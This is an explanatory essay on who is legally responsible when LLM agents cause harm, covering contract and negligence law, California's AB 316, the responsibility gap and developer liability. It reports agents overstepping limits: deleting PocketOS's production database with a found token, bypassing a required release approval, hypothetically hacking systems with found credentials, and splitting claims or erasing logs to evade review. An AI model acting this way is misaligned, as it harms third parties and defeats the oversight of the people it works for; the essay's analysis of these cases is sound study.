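# Accountability and regulatory evasion by LLM agents acting for users

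## What LLM agents do for users and why responsibility is hard to assign

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing. An LLM agent runs such a model in a loop with tools, so that it can take actions such as browsing the web, making payments or running code. People and firms now use agents to buy goods, write software, answer customers and negotiate. Some of these actions harm third parties, and some break rules that nobody told the agent to break.

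When a human employee breaks the law, a court can start by holding the employee responsible. An LLM agent has no money and cannot go to prison, so someone else has to answer for what it did, and it is often unclear who. A related worry is that agents, or people working through them, may end up in situations where a regulation exists but nobody can enforce it.

### How an agent works

A language model by itself produces only text. It becomes an agent when ordinary software, called the wrapper, sends it text and acts on its replies. The user states a task in plain language. The wrapper sends the task to the model along with standing instructions from whoever built or configured the agent, a record of what has happened so far, and a list of available tools. The model may reply with a request to use a tool, such as searching the mailbox for "refund". The wrapper runs the search, adds the result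 to the record and sends everything back to the model, which can then make another request. This repeats until the model returns a final answer or the wrapper reaches a limit on time or money.

*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) traces much the same cycle to find where a decision is made. The model keeps no memory between calls, so the wrapper has to supply all the continuity. The model also cannot act directly. Only the wrapper can turn its suggestions, however bad, into actions, so whoever writes the wrapper can add a check at that point, such as a list of forbidden commands or a pause until a human approves.

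An agent's tools are mostly conventional code, which does the same thing every time, but the model that chooses among them may take different steps on different days for the same task. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and a working group from the country's legal community, points out that the range of tools usually determines how much damage an agent can do. An agent that can only search the web can mislead its user. OpenClaw, a personal assistant with broad default access to its user's device, can do much of what the user could do at the keyboard.

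### The parties behind one action

Even a simple action by an agent usually involves several companies. The developer trains the model. The agent provider builds the product around it, such as a browser assistant or a coding tool. The deployer is the business that configures the agent and puts it into service. The user is the person or firm that gives the agent a task and for whom it acts. One party can fill two of these roles. For example, a shop owner who sets up an assistant on the shop's computer is both deployer and user, and some developers sell their own agents. A third party is anyone the action affects who has no contract with the developer, provider, deployer or user.

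The IMDA working group listed nine kinds of actor because it counted tool makers, the platforms on which others build agents, and the firms that coordinate multi-step workflows as separate kinds. It also noticed that developers have the most influence over how a model behaves in general but can see little of what any particular business does with it. Deployers and users know the task and its dangers, but they cannot change the model.

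Contracts connect most of the parties in the chain and largely determine which of them bears each risk. Someone outside a contract ordinarily cannot enforce it, a rule lawyers call privity. If every company's terms warn that agents may behave unexpectedly and make the next party responsible, the risk passes down to the user, who is often the least able to bear it.

### Legal terms

An agent is not a legal person, so a claim has to begin with legal attribution, the rule by which the law treats an agent's action as a person's. Courts have already done this for simpler software. In *Quoine v B2C2*, a 2020 Singapore case, trading programs exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate after a technical failure, and the court had to decide whose knowledge mattered in judging whether the trades were a mistake. According to an article in Solicitors Journal, the majority looked to the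 programmer's state of mind when the program was written. This approach works for a program with fixed rules, but much less well for an agent that may take steps its programmer never contemplated.

Once attribution settles whose act it was, a claimant must still show that this person has to pay. Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. It requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, and a foreseeable kind of loss resulting from the breach. Under strict liability, defendants pay even if they took reasonable care. Product liability, which makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products, is usually strict, but its coverage of software varies. The Society for Computers and Law's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports that the English regime typically covers AI only inside a tangible product, while the European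 Union's new directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

Vicarious liability makes one party, typically an employer, answer for the wrongs of another acting for it. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group, concluded in a July 2026 statement summarised by SCL that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system under English law, because the system itself cannot owe duties or incur liability. An employer may still be liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly. In criminal law, a prosecutor must prove for most serious crimes that the accused meant to do the act or at least knew of the risk. When an agent departs from its instructions, there may be no such person. The intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, has made this a practical problem.

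Liability, a legal duty to pay or be punished for a harm, is narrower than accountability, which means being identifiable, having to explain an action, and facing consequences for it. Establishing one does not necessarily establish the other. An insurer may pay for a loss that nobody ever explains. Hong Kong's banking regulator tells bank boards that they remain accountable for all AI-driven decisions, but Solicitors Journal cautions that such a statement may inform a later lawsuit without deciding who is liable.

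### A refund and a million-dollar loss

Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to get a refund from a supplier. The agent finds a stored password, uses it to enter the supplier's computer system, and deletes order records. The deletion costs the supplier $1 million, but the shop has only $20,000 in assets.

If a court holds the shop liable for everything, the supplier gets back only two per cent of its loss, so it has a strong reason to pursue the agent provider and the model developer too. Both have a defence. The provider built a general assistant and warned customers about its limits. The developer trained a model that many businesses use, and had never heard of this supplier. The shop owner also has a defence, having asked for something lawful. Yet each of them controlled something that might have prevented the loss: where the password was kept, whether the agent could use credentials it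 found, or how firmly the training discouraged breaking in.

Philosophers call this the problem of many hands: many people contribute to a harm, but no single contribution is large or careless enough to make the person behind it clearly responsible. IMDA notes that it may be unclear how to divide the blame even when all the facts are known, and that getting all the facts may be too expensive or may be hindered by trade secrets. Some members of the working group were unconvinced, saying that courts routinely apportion fault among several parties and that difficult evidence is not new. Others thought the imbalance of information in agent cases was unique.

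Responsibility is also hard to assign because nobody chose the break-in. When an agent does as its user asked, a court can treat the act as carrying out the user's intention, but a user who asks an agent to recover a refund has not asked it to break into anyone's system. The IMDA group heard of a case in which an agent had fixed a bug in a company's code and needed the head of engineering, who was off work in another time zone, to approve the release. The agent found a way around the approval step and released the fix. The company presumably wanted the fix released eventually, but its procedure forbade releasing it without approval.

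In negligence, much then depends on how one describes the harm, because courts generally ask whether the type of harm was foreseeable, not the manner in which it came about. If the supplier's loss is "financial damage to a business the agent was dealing with", the shop owner should perhaps have foreseen it, but few shopkeepers would expect a refund request to lead to "destruction of records by an intruder". The Singapore group had the same problem with a hypothetical case in which a personal assistant hacks a cloud provider to get its sleeping user's details and book a class before it fills up. One view was that the hack was a wildly disproportionate escalation and so too remote. Another was that the hack was foreseeable because everyone now knows agents do unexpected things. The second argument is too broad, since it would make every harm foreseeable to everybody, and the group saw that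 foreseeability would remain a problem unless someone first defined the type of harm. It also accepted that the hack could have happened even if every party had taken reasonable care. Under a pure negligence rule, the victim would then bear the loss.

The evidence is also split among several parties. The shop has the instruction, the agent provider probably has the record of tool calls, and the developer has the training data and test results. The supplier, who must prove the case, may have only an access log showing a login with a valid password. Many agents write out reasoning as they work, which could serve as evidence, but IMDA warns that this text may not accurately represent how the model arrived at its action.

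Responsibility is even harder to assign when one agent delegates to another. Suppose the shop's agent passes the request "get our order history from the supplier" to a second agent, from another company, and the second agent finds the password. No message in the chain contains an illegal request, and two more companies could be sued.

### The PocketOS deletion

A real case at PocketOS has several of these features. The company sells software that car rental firms use to manage reservations and payments. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, the live one its customers depended on. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and Railway hosted the database. Anthropic was therefore the developer, Cursor's maker the agent provider, and PocketOS the user. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI,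 also lists PocketOS as the deployer.

According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which PocketOS's founder, Crane, posted the next day, the agent was doing a routine job in a test environment when it ran into mismatched credentials. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume. The deletion took a single command and nine seconds. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, and Crane wrote that he had no idea it also allowed deletions. Deleting the volume also erased the backups, and the newest copy he could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of them. These people were third parties who had no contract with PocketOS or Anthropic.

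Crane wrote this before anyone had recovered the data. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported for ABC News that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane. Railway had kept off-site copies. The lasting loss was therefore far smaller than the first account implied, though the disruption that weekend was real.

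The parties immediately disagreed about who was at fault. Crane blamed Cursor, whose safety rules were only text that the model could fail to follow, and Railway, whose interface let a volume be destroyed without confirmation. He put off the question of Anthropic's share. Railway's chief executive spoke of a "rogue customer AI" holding a token with full permissions. Crane said that Railway's tokens could not be restricted. Writing on Railway's behalf in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab said that narrower tokens existed but conceded that the set-up process did not make the right choice obvious. Railway's dashboard already let users undo a deletion within 48 hours, and within days the company extended this to the route the agent had used. Railway explained itself in public and changed its product without a court finding it liable.

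When Crane asked the agent for its reasons, it listed the rules it had broken, and he called this a confession. The list is decent evidence that the agent's instructions included such rules, which Crane says matched Cursor's documentation and his own project's settings. But it is poor evidence of why the deletion happened, because the model generated it afterwards, in answer to an accusing question.

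### The responsibility gap

Philosophers discussed this problem before LLM agents existed. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that it is just to hold people responsible only for what they control, which means that they know the relevant facts and can choose among alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer passes control to the operator through the operating manual. The person who lights a candle is responsible if it burns down the house in normal use, but the manufacturer is responsible if it explodes. Responsibility is harder to assign when a machine learns while it works. Matthias imagines a lift system that keeps adjusting to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor, at great expense. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator could have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings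 since delivery. Matthias uses the term "responsibility gap" for cases like this, where nobody has enough control over a machine's action to take responsibility for it. Giving up learning machines would avoid the gap, but he thought that was unrealistic.

The argument needs some adjustment for LLM agents. Most use a model that stays fixed while in service, so the developer can at least test the model it sells. Agents are still unpredictable, because nobody can tell what a neural network has learned by inspecting it, as Matthias stressed, and no test can cover every situation in which people will use an agent.

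The usual reply is that people made all the choices that mattered. They trained the model, gave it a browser and a command line, left a powerful token in a file, and put the agent to work without requiring approval for deletions. Wood (2024) argues in *Reply to Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence* that in almost all cases there are people who are obviously responsible for the decision to deploy autonomous weapons and for what follows. Members of the IMDA group likewise called the degree of autonomy a design choice, and argued that those who grant more of it may be accepting the risk of unintended behaviour. Burgess holds the agent's owner ultimately responsible, because each party in the chain is free to refuse what the previous one offers and the owner is the last to accept and act.

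Matthias anticipated part of this. In a footnote, he allows that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without advertising the dangers, but he treats this as separate from responsibility for the particular failure. He is right that they differ, but responsibility for selling a risky product may matter more to a supplier who has lost $1 million. The reply shows that people are responsible for taking a risk. It does not show that the shop owner did something equivalent to breaking into the supplier's system, or how to divide the bill among people who each took part of the risk. Risk-taking alone can justify compensation, but usually not blame or criminal punishment. The PocketOS deletion looks much more like a problem of many hands than a true responsibility gap, because human decisions about the token, the missing confirmation and the missing approval step explain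 much of it.

Philosophers still dispute whether responsibility gaps exist and whether they would matter. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, accepts that one can consistently deny such gaps, as Tigard does, but argues that anyone who admits they exist is thereby admitting a problem. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, but lawmakers, unlike moral philosophers, can simply name someone to pay, because strict liability does not depend on control over the particular act.

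### Three forms of regulatory evasion

Deciding who must pay is of little use if the rule is never applied. Regulatory evasion means escaping a rule, and there are three ways to do it.

An agent, or a person using one, can break a rule without being seen. If the agent in the supplier example also erased the access log, the supplier might know that its records were gone but never learn who took them. This kind of concealment depends on there being no record of who acted, so some proposals would require agents to have identifiers that can be checked and logs of what they do.

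An agent can also follow the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. Suppose a human must approve any refund claim above $1,000. An agent with $10,000 to recover could submit eleven claims, each below the threshold, and no human would review any of them. A dishonest owner might order this, or the agent might do it unprompted because it is a convenient way to finish the task.

Finally, there may be no one within reach to enforce the rule against. The agent's owner may be anonymous or live in a country that will not cooperate, or the company that launched the agent may have dissolved while the agent keeps running. This differs from the case of the shop owner with $20,000, whom the supplier can find and successfully sue, but who cannot pay the remaining $980,000.

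## The case that users and deployers answer under existing law

The simplest way to assign responsibility is to treat an LLM agent as an instrument. The shop owner who sent an agent to recover a refund chose to use it, decided what it could access, and would have kept the money. The owner therefore bears the risk too, as they would with a delivery van, and courts can reach that result under existing law.

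Supporters also have practical reasons. If delegating a task to software removed responsibility for it, people would delegate the tasks they least wanted to answer for. A supplier knows its customer but may never find out which company trained the model behind the customer's assistant. Contract law and negligence also apply to an agent as soon as it is in use, whereas a new statute takes years to pass.

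Lawmakers adopted this view for contracts more than 25 years ago, and it works well there. It is harder to apply to damage like the deletion of the supplier's records.

### Contracts made by software

The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA, 1999) is a model statute that nearly every US state has adopted. It defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that someone uses to initiate an action or respond to electronic records without human review. In their official comments, the drafters call such a program a tool and write that "the employer of a tool is responsible for the results". If a shop's computer sends out a purchase order when stock runs low, the order is the shop's act under section 9, just as if an employee had typed it.

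Under Section 14, as Minnesota enacted it in *Minnesota Statutes, Sec. 325L.14* (2025), two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. An electronic agent can also contract with a human, and ordinary contract law determines the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule. As the law firm Baker McKenzie explains, nobody can deny a contract legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". E-SIGN leaves the courts to decide when an action is attributable.

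The UETA drafters had in mind programs that follow preset instructions. But they foresaw that artificial intelligence might one day produce agents able "to act autonomously, and not just automatically", and they expected courts to interpret the definition accordingly. An LLM agent plainly fits the definition's wording.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law, UNCITRAL (2025), wrote its Model Law on Automated Contracting with AI in mind. A model law binds nobody until a state enacts it, but this one contains the most exact statement of the instrument theory. Under article 7, the parties to a contract can agree on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions. Without such an agreement, the law attributes the action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". According to the official guide, this is the person with the strongest link to the action. A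 court may consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings, who benefited, what kind of contract it was, and what is customary in the trade. The user need not have known about the individual steps, and cannot avoid attribution merely because the outcome was unexpected. Under article 10, using an automated system does not in itself excuse anyone from complying with the law.

An agent's error tests the theory, for example when the shop's agent orders 1,000 boxes but the owner wanted 100. Section 10 of UETA lets an individual cancel a mistake they made while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, if that agent gave them no chance to correct it and they report it promptly, return the goods and have not benefited from them. It does not give the same right to a person whose own agent made the error. The owner would have to rely on the general law of mistake, unless the parties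 had agreed on an error-checking procedure that the other side failed to follow.

UNCITRAL offers states an optional article under which the supplier could not rely on the order if the shop could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the shop did not expect it. An order for 1,000 boxes from a shop that has never bought more than 100 might qualify, but an order for 150 probably would not, and the shop would have to pay for the extra boxes. Businesses can also settle such matters in advance by contract. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) provides draft standard terms, which the European Law Institute had not yet approved in May 2026.

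These rules cover only contracts. UETA applies only to transactions between people, and its comments exclude "unilateral or non-transactional actions". UNCITRAL likewise separates attribution from liability, and leaves open any claim a user may have against the company providing the system. If the shop's agent agrees to a reduced refund, the shop is probably bound. But if the agent enters the supplier's system and deletes records, it is not making or performing a contract, so the supplier must base its claim on other law.

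### Authority, employment and supervision

Agency law applies when one person (the agent) acts on behalf of another (the principal). An agent has actual authority to do whatever the principal has expressly or impliedly told it to do. It has apparent authority when the principal's words or conduct lead a third party reasonably to believe that it is authorised. Suppose the shop owner tells the assistant to accept no less than $9,000 of a $10,000 refund, and tells the supplier that the assistant handles all refunds. If the assistant settles for $7,000, it acts without actual authority, but the supplier could probably hold the shop to the deal under apparent authority. Baker McKenzie applies the doctrine to AI agents by asking which permissions, credentials and instructions a company gave the agent and how it presented the agent to others.

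An LLM agent is not an agent in the legal sense. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a 2006 summary of case law that US courts often follow, requires an agent to be a person and treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. A human agent who exceeds their authority can be personally liable to a third party who relied on that authority. If a court decides that software lacked authority, the third party has no agent to hold liable.

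Authority rules can therefore help a user escape liability, since no shop owner authorises a break-in. The instrument theory does not depend on authority, so the case for holding users responsible for unexpected actions is stronger if the software is called a tool rather than an agent. Agency arguments can also place liability on parties other than the deployer. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), which summarises an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, reports that a court let discrimination claims proceed against the software company Workday on the theory that its screening tool acted as an agent of the employers who used it. This exposed the vendor to direct liability, in addition to the employers.

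Vicarious liability would be the most useful doctrine for the supplier, because an employer can be liable for an employee's wrong even when the employer took every care. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concluded that the doctrine does not apply to AI systems under English law. Baker McKenzie is more optimistic about the United States, where it thinks general agency principles favour holding the people and companies behind the agent liable, but it cites no decision making a user vicariously liable for what an LLM agent did.

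A court could extend the doctrine by asking whether an employer would be liable if a human employee had done the same thing, but even then the answer is not obvious. Many US courts hold an employer liable only if the employee was trying to serve the employer. An employee who breaks into a supplier's office to recover the employer's money meets that requirement, but the employer would argue that burglary is not part of the job of collecting a refund.

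Negligent supervision fits better because it concerns the employer's own carelessness in choosing, training or overseeing someone. Traditionally, it still requires an employee who does wrong, and often an employer who had reason to know that the employee was dangerous. A court can instead apply ordinary negligence and ask whether the deployer selected, configured and monitored the agent with reasonable care. What the deployer knew still matters. After well-publicised incidents such as the PocketOS deletion, a business that leaves a powerful access token where an agent can find it will find it harder to argue that the result was unforeseeable.

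### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known decision about a company's responsibility for a chatbot applied ordinary negligence law. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt booked a flight after his grandmother's death. Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly suggested that he could claim the airline's reduced bereavement fare after travelling, and the airline refused to refund the difference. In February 2024, the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which hears small claims, awarded him damages of 650.88 Canadian dollars. The tribunal found that the airline "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate" (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*).

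The claim was for negligent misrepresentation. According to the Canadian law firm Lerners, the tribunal had to find that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, the chatbot's statement was untrue or misleading, the airline made it negligently, Moffatt relied on it, and the reliance cost him money. None of these findings requires the chatbot to be a person or to have been negligent itself.

Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal inferred that the airline was "in effect" suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". Many accounts of the case attribute the separate-entity argument to Air Canada itself. The airline's argument was poor, so we cannot tell from its failure how a court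 would treat a better one.

Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list of private-law scholars, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. The case was also easy on its facts, because Moffatt was a customer reading the airline's own website, and any airline can foresee that customers will act on what they read there about fares. The chatbot gave a wrong answer but took no other action. The supplier, by contrast, never asked the shop's agent for anything, and has to show that a refund request could foreseeably end in a break-in.

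### California's AB 316

California bars defendants from arguing that an agent acted by itself and so broke the link between them and the harm. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which the governor approved on 13 October 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. The barred defense, in the new section's wording, is that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*, 2026).

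Under the statute, defendants may still raise any other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and may present evidence that someone else was partly or wholly at fault. The California Legislature (2025) clarified these exceptions in an amendment on 2 September 2025. An earlier analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee listed the technology trade group TechNet and the state's Chamber of Commerce as opponents, and the California Federation of Labor Unions as a supporter. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

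AB 316 is narrow because it creates no new claim. A plaintiff must still prove negligence, a defective product or some other recognised wrong. Developers lose the same defence as users. In the supplier's lawsuit, the shop owner could not escape responsibility by arguing that the agent acted by itself. The owner could still argue that no reasonable shopkeeper would have expected this and that the agent provider should have blocked the login.

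The argument that the agent acted autonomously, which the California statute bars, rests on much the same evidence as the argument that nobody could have foreseen the harm, which it permits. Records showing that the agent chose the break-in without any instruction would support both, so judges will have to let a jury consider them for one purpose and not the other. The statute will make the most difference where that kind of harm was predictable and the defendant can point only to the machine's independence. When an agent does something truly surprising, the defendant can still make the better argument, that the harm was unforeseeable.

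### What regulators have asked of deployers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, shares the view that existing law is enough for now. *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told lawmakers in April 2026 that the FTC would use its existing powers against deceptive AI claims and AI-assisted fraud, but should not become a general AI regulator. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September, he promised to resist talk of agents that "break loose" and have wills of their own, and said that "the man who wielded the hammer" should suffer the consequences, according to *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About 'Rogue' AI* (Bolt, 2026). *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) reports that he opposed new legislation until product liability and consumer protection law had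 proved insufficient. Even then, he warned against listening only to established companies about how they would like to be regulated.

Ferguson also said that in many supposed escapes, the audit trails would show that people had instructed the agents to do what they did. That may be true of the incidents he had in mind, but Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, points out that the PocketOS agent broke its written rules, although it never exceeded the access it was given. The hammer comparison holds up better if people are responsible for the access they give an agent as well as for their instructions. The people who connected the agent to a live database gave it the power to delete that database, whatever instructions they wrote.

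It also matters who is using the tool. In 2024, as a commissioner, Ferguson dissented from an FTC case against Rytr, a writing service that could generate fake consumer reviews. He argued that the provider of a tool with lawful uses is responsible only if it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use it to break the law. This view puts most of the responsibility on users. The FTC has since opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the safety evaluator METR. The investigation reportedly covers incidents in which agents operated outside their test environments. This is compatible with Ferguson's view, because a developer that runs its own agent is also the agent's user.

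The speech has no legal force, and Brinsa stresses that no rule, statute or court decision supports it. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) says the FTC has cut back enforcement over what AI products can do but still pursues companies for false statements about them. If that pattern holds, the FTC would be more likely to pursue a provider that falsely advertised its agent as unable to act without approval than a shop owner who configured one carelessly.

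On 22 January 2026, Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information announced guidance from IMDA that tells businesses what care to take when deploying agents (*Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists its four parts: assessing and bounding the risks in advance, making humans meaningfully accountable, putting technical controls and processes in place, and enabling end users to act responsibly. The underlying principle is that humans are ultimately accountable, according to Young's Business Times report, *Singapore unveils new framework to rein in risks of autonomous AI agents* (2026).

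The law firm CMS describes the framework as a best-practice guide. A court could use it as evidence of what a careful deployer does, though it does not determine who pays after an accident. US security agencies have recommended similar precautions, including human oversight, logging and giving agents no more access than they need. Frankfurt Kurnit warns that conduct which passes for reasonable care today may look negligent once industry standards are established. Such guidance helps to answer the complaint that negligence law is unclear because nobody knows what reasonable care with an agent involves. Organisations with technical staff are the most likely to be able to follow it, while a shopkeeper who bought an assistant to save time may have nobody who can assess and limit its risks.

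### Whether users can carry the responsibility

Consumers are in an even worse position. An agent may take hundreds of steps in a few minutes, and a person who asked it for a cheap flight sees only the result. An agent that asks for permission at every step is of little use, and people soon approve its requests without reading them. It seems unfair to hold people responsible for conduct they could not watch or predict.

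Negligence law requires only the care a reasonable person would take, so someone who uses a well-known assistant for its advertised purpose, with the ordinary settings, has probably not been careless. This protects the consumer but leaves the victim to bear the loss, as in the IMDA working group's example of the hacked cloud provider.

Under contract law, by contrast, a consumer can be bound by an agent's purchase without having been careless. UETA's error rule was written for people clicking through a website, and someone who sends an agent to the same website loses much of the rule's protection. UNCITRAL's optional article would help the consumer if the seller should have noticed that something was wrong. A legislature could go further and give consumers a short period to cancel their agents' purchases, but this would be new law, which supporters of this view say is unnecessary.

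The argument from control is much stronger against a business that deploys an agent, such as PocketOS, than against a person using one to book a holiday. The business can test the agent, restrict its access, require approval for dangerous actions, or decide not to use an agent for the task at all.

Another objection is that blame may fall on the nearest human because that human is easy to find. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this the moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's account, the human operator of an automated system absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the system and the organisations that designed it. One of her examples is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots with little practice flying by hand at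 high altitude stalled the aircraft. Much of the public discussion focused on the pilots' mistakes and paid less attention to how automation had left them unprepared.

Agents make this easy to repeat. Brinsa imagines an employee who asks an agent to resolve a customer complaint and expects a draft reply. The employer has connected the agent to customer records and outgoing email, and the software company has set it to send messages without confirmation. If the agent emails private information to the wrong person, the employee's request is the most visible human act, although the employee controlled neither the agent's access nor its ability to send without confirmation.

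Proponents reply that liability under existing law can extend beyond the person closest to the agent's action. An employer is ordinarily liable to third parties for an employee's negligence. AB 316 expressly preserves a deployer's right to present evidence of the provider's fault, and UNCITRAL leaves the user's claims against the provider intact. Frankfurt Kurnit adds that contracts between businesses do not bind consumers or regulators, and that courts may scrutinise a disclaimer from a company that controlled the agent in practice.

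This reply is good in principle, but in practice the deployer needs the provider's records to show what went wrong, and the money to fight a much larger company over them. A bank can do that, but the owner of one shop would probably settle or lose, and the law would have unintentionally produced a moral crumple zone. Compensation law also does little for the employee, who may lose a job or a reputation even if the employer pays in full.

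Finally, many deployers cannot pay for the harm their agents can do. Supporters can answer that people with few assets already drive cars and run restaurants, and that the usual remedy is insurance. But existing law requires drivers to carry insurance in most places, and no comparable general duty applies to people who use agents. A liable party with little to lose also has less reason to prevent harm, which is one of the main arguments for making developers pay.

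### The supplier's claim

The supplier whose records the agent deleted would start with a claim against the shop, its own customer. Attributing the deletion to the shop should be the easiest part of the claim, because the shop set the agent to work on its business and, in California, could not defend itself by saying that the agent had acted autonomously. The supplier would need to link the login to the shop's agent, and would probably have to demand records from the shop and the provider to do so.

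To prove negligence, the supplier would then have to show that the shop owed it a duty of care. Courts in many common-law countries restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss, so the supplier would try to present the deletion as damage to its property, or argue that its dealings with the shop created a duty. Since a bad outcome alone does not prove carelessness, the supplier would also have to identify something careless the shop did, such as leaving the password where the agent could read it, giving the agent access that a refund did not require, or ignoring the provider's warnings.

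The supplier must then prove that the shop's carelessness caused the loss. If the carelessness was leaving the password in reach, the supplier can argue that the agent could not have logged in without it. If it was a failure to read the warnings, the supplier must show that reading them would have made a difference. The supplier must also persuade the court that the type of harm was foreseeable, which is probably its hardest task, and prove that the lost records were worth $1 million. If the supplier kept no backups or let anyone with an old password delete everything, the shop may reply that the supplier was careless too.

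A lawsuit for intentional trespass or hacking would avoid some of these problems but raise the question of whose intention counts. The shop owner's permission to use the agent would not settle whether the supplier had allowed the agent in. The parties in *Amazon v. Perplexity* also dispute this issue.

If the supplier wins on every point, it gets a $1 million judgment against a shop with $20,000. If it also sues the agent provider, the court might put 70 per cent of the fault on the shop and 30 per cent on the provider. Where each defendant pays only its own share, the supplier would then collect $20,000 from the shop and $300,000 from the provider, even though the court found the provider less at fault.

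## The case that developers should pay

In the refund example, the supplier can win every point against the shop and still lose $980,000. People who want developers to pay point out that the company that trained the model could pay the whole judgment, and that it had a chance to make break-ins less likely before any shop installed the agent.

People who think developers should pay point first to control. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, says that developers of frontier models, the most capable ones, have exclusive control over design choices, training data, testing and safety mechanisms. A shopkeeper can move a password out of the agent's reach, but cannot retrain the model to stop using passwords it finds.

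Precautions may also cost less when the developer takes them. Suppose 1,000 shops use the same model, and each could reduce its risk by spending $5,000 on precautions, or $5 million in all. The developer might get the same result with a single $1 million change to the model's training. Economists call the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply the cheapest cost avoider, and generally want the law to make that party pay.

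Developers can also afford to pay. Ramakrishnan writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that a handful of AI companies and their cloud partners are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on the next generation of systems. A $1 million judgment that would bankrupt the shop would have little effect on one of these companies.

### How contracts move the loss

The remaining complaint is that developers use contracts to pass the cost of accidents to their customers. They do this mostly through liability caps, which limit what a customer can recover, and indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses.

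Suppose the agent provider's terms cap its liability at a year's fees, which for this shop are $600. If the shop pays the supplier everything it has, it can recover at most $600 from the provider. If the shop has also agreed to indemnify the developer, and the supplier sues the developer and collects $1 million, the developer can demand that money from the shop. The shop could pay no more than $20,000, but a bank in the same position would have to repay the full amount.

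The Future of Life Institute objects that these clauses put the risk on smaller companies that can barely test the model and cannot fix it. A Californian deployer can no longer argue in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously, and may have signed away most of what it could recover from the developer. Baker Botts advises organisations to check what indemnities their vendors owe them and how any liability cap interacts with the loss of that defence.

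The supplier signed neither contract, so it is free to sue the developer directly if the law gives it a claim.

### Incentives to take care

The economic argument for making developers pay depends on companies being at least partly motivated by profit. According to a Lawfare article, a company launching an agent may skip further safety measures if they cost more than the liability claims they would prevent.

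Suppose that without precautions the shop's agent has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing the $1 million loss. The expected loss, the probability multiplied by the amount, is $10,000. Precautions costing $5,000 would cut the chance to 0.2 per cent and the expected loss to $2,000. They are worth taking because they cost less than the $8,000 reduction in expected loss.

But the shop can never pay more than its $20,000. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof. The shop's expected payment is $200 without precautions and $40 with them, so it would be spending $5,000 to save $160. The precautions would cover their cost only if the shop had at least $625,000 to lose, because 0.8 per cent of $625,000 is $5,000.

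Now suppose the supplier can sue the developer, which can pay in full. We assume that precautions cost the developer the same $5,000 per shop, so that its only advantage is its wealth.

| Rule | Defendant's expected cost without precautions | Defendant's expected cost with precautions | Expected loss left with the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop strictly liable | $200 | $5,040 | $9,800 |
| Developer liable in negligence | $10,000 | $5,000 | $2,000 |
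| Developer strictly liable | $10,000 | $7,000 | $0 |

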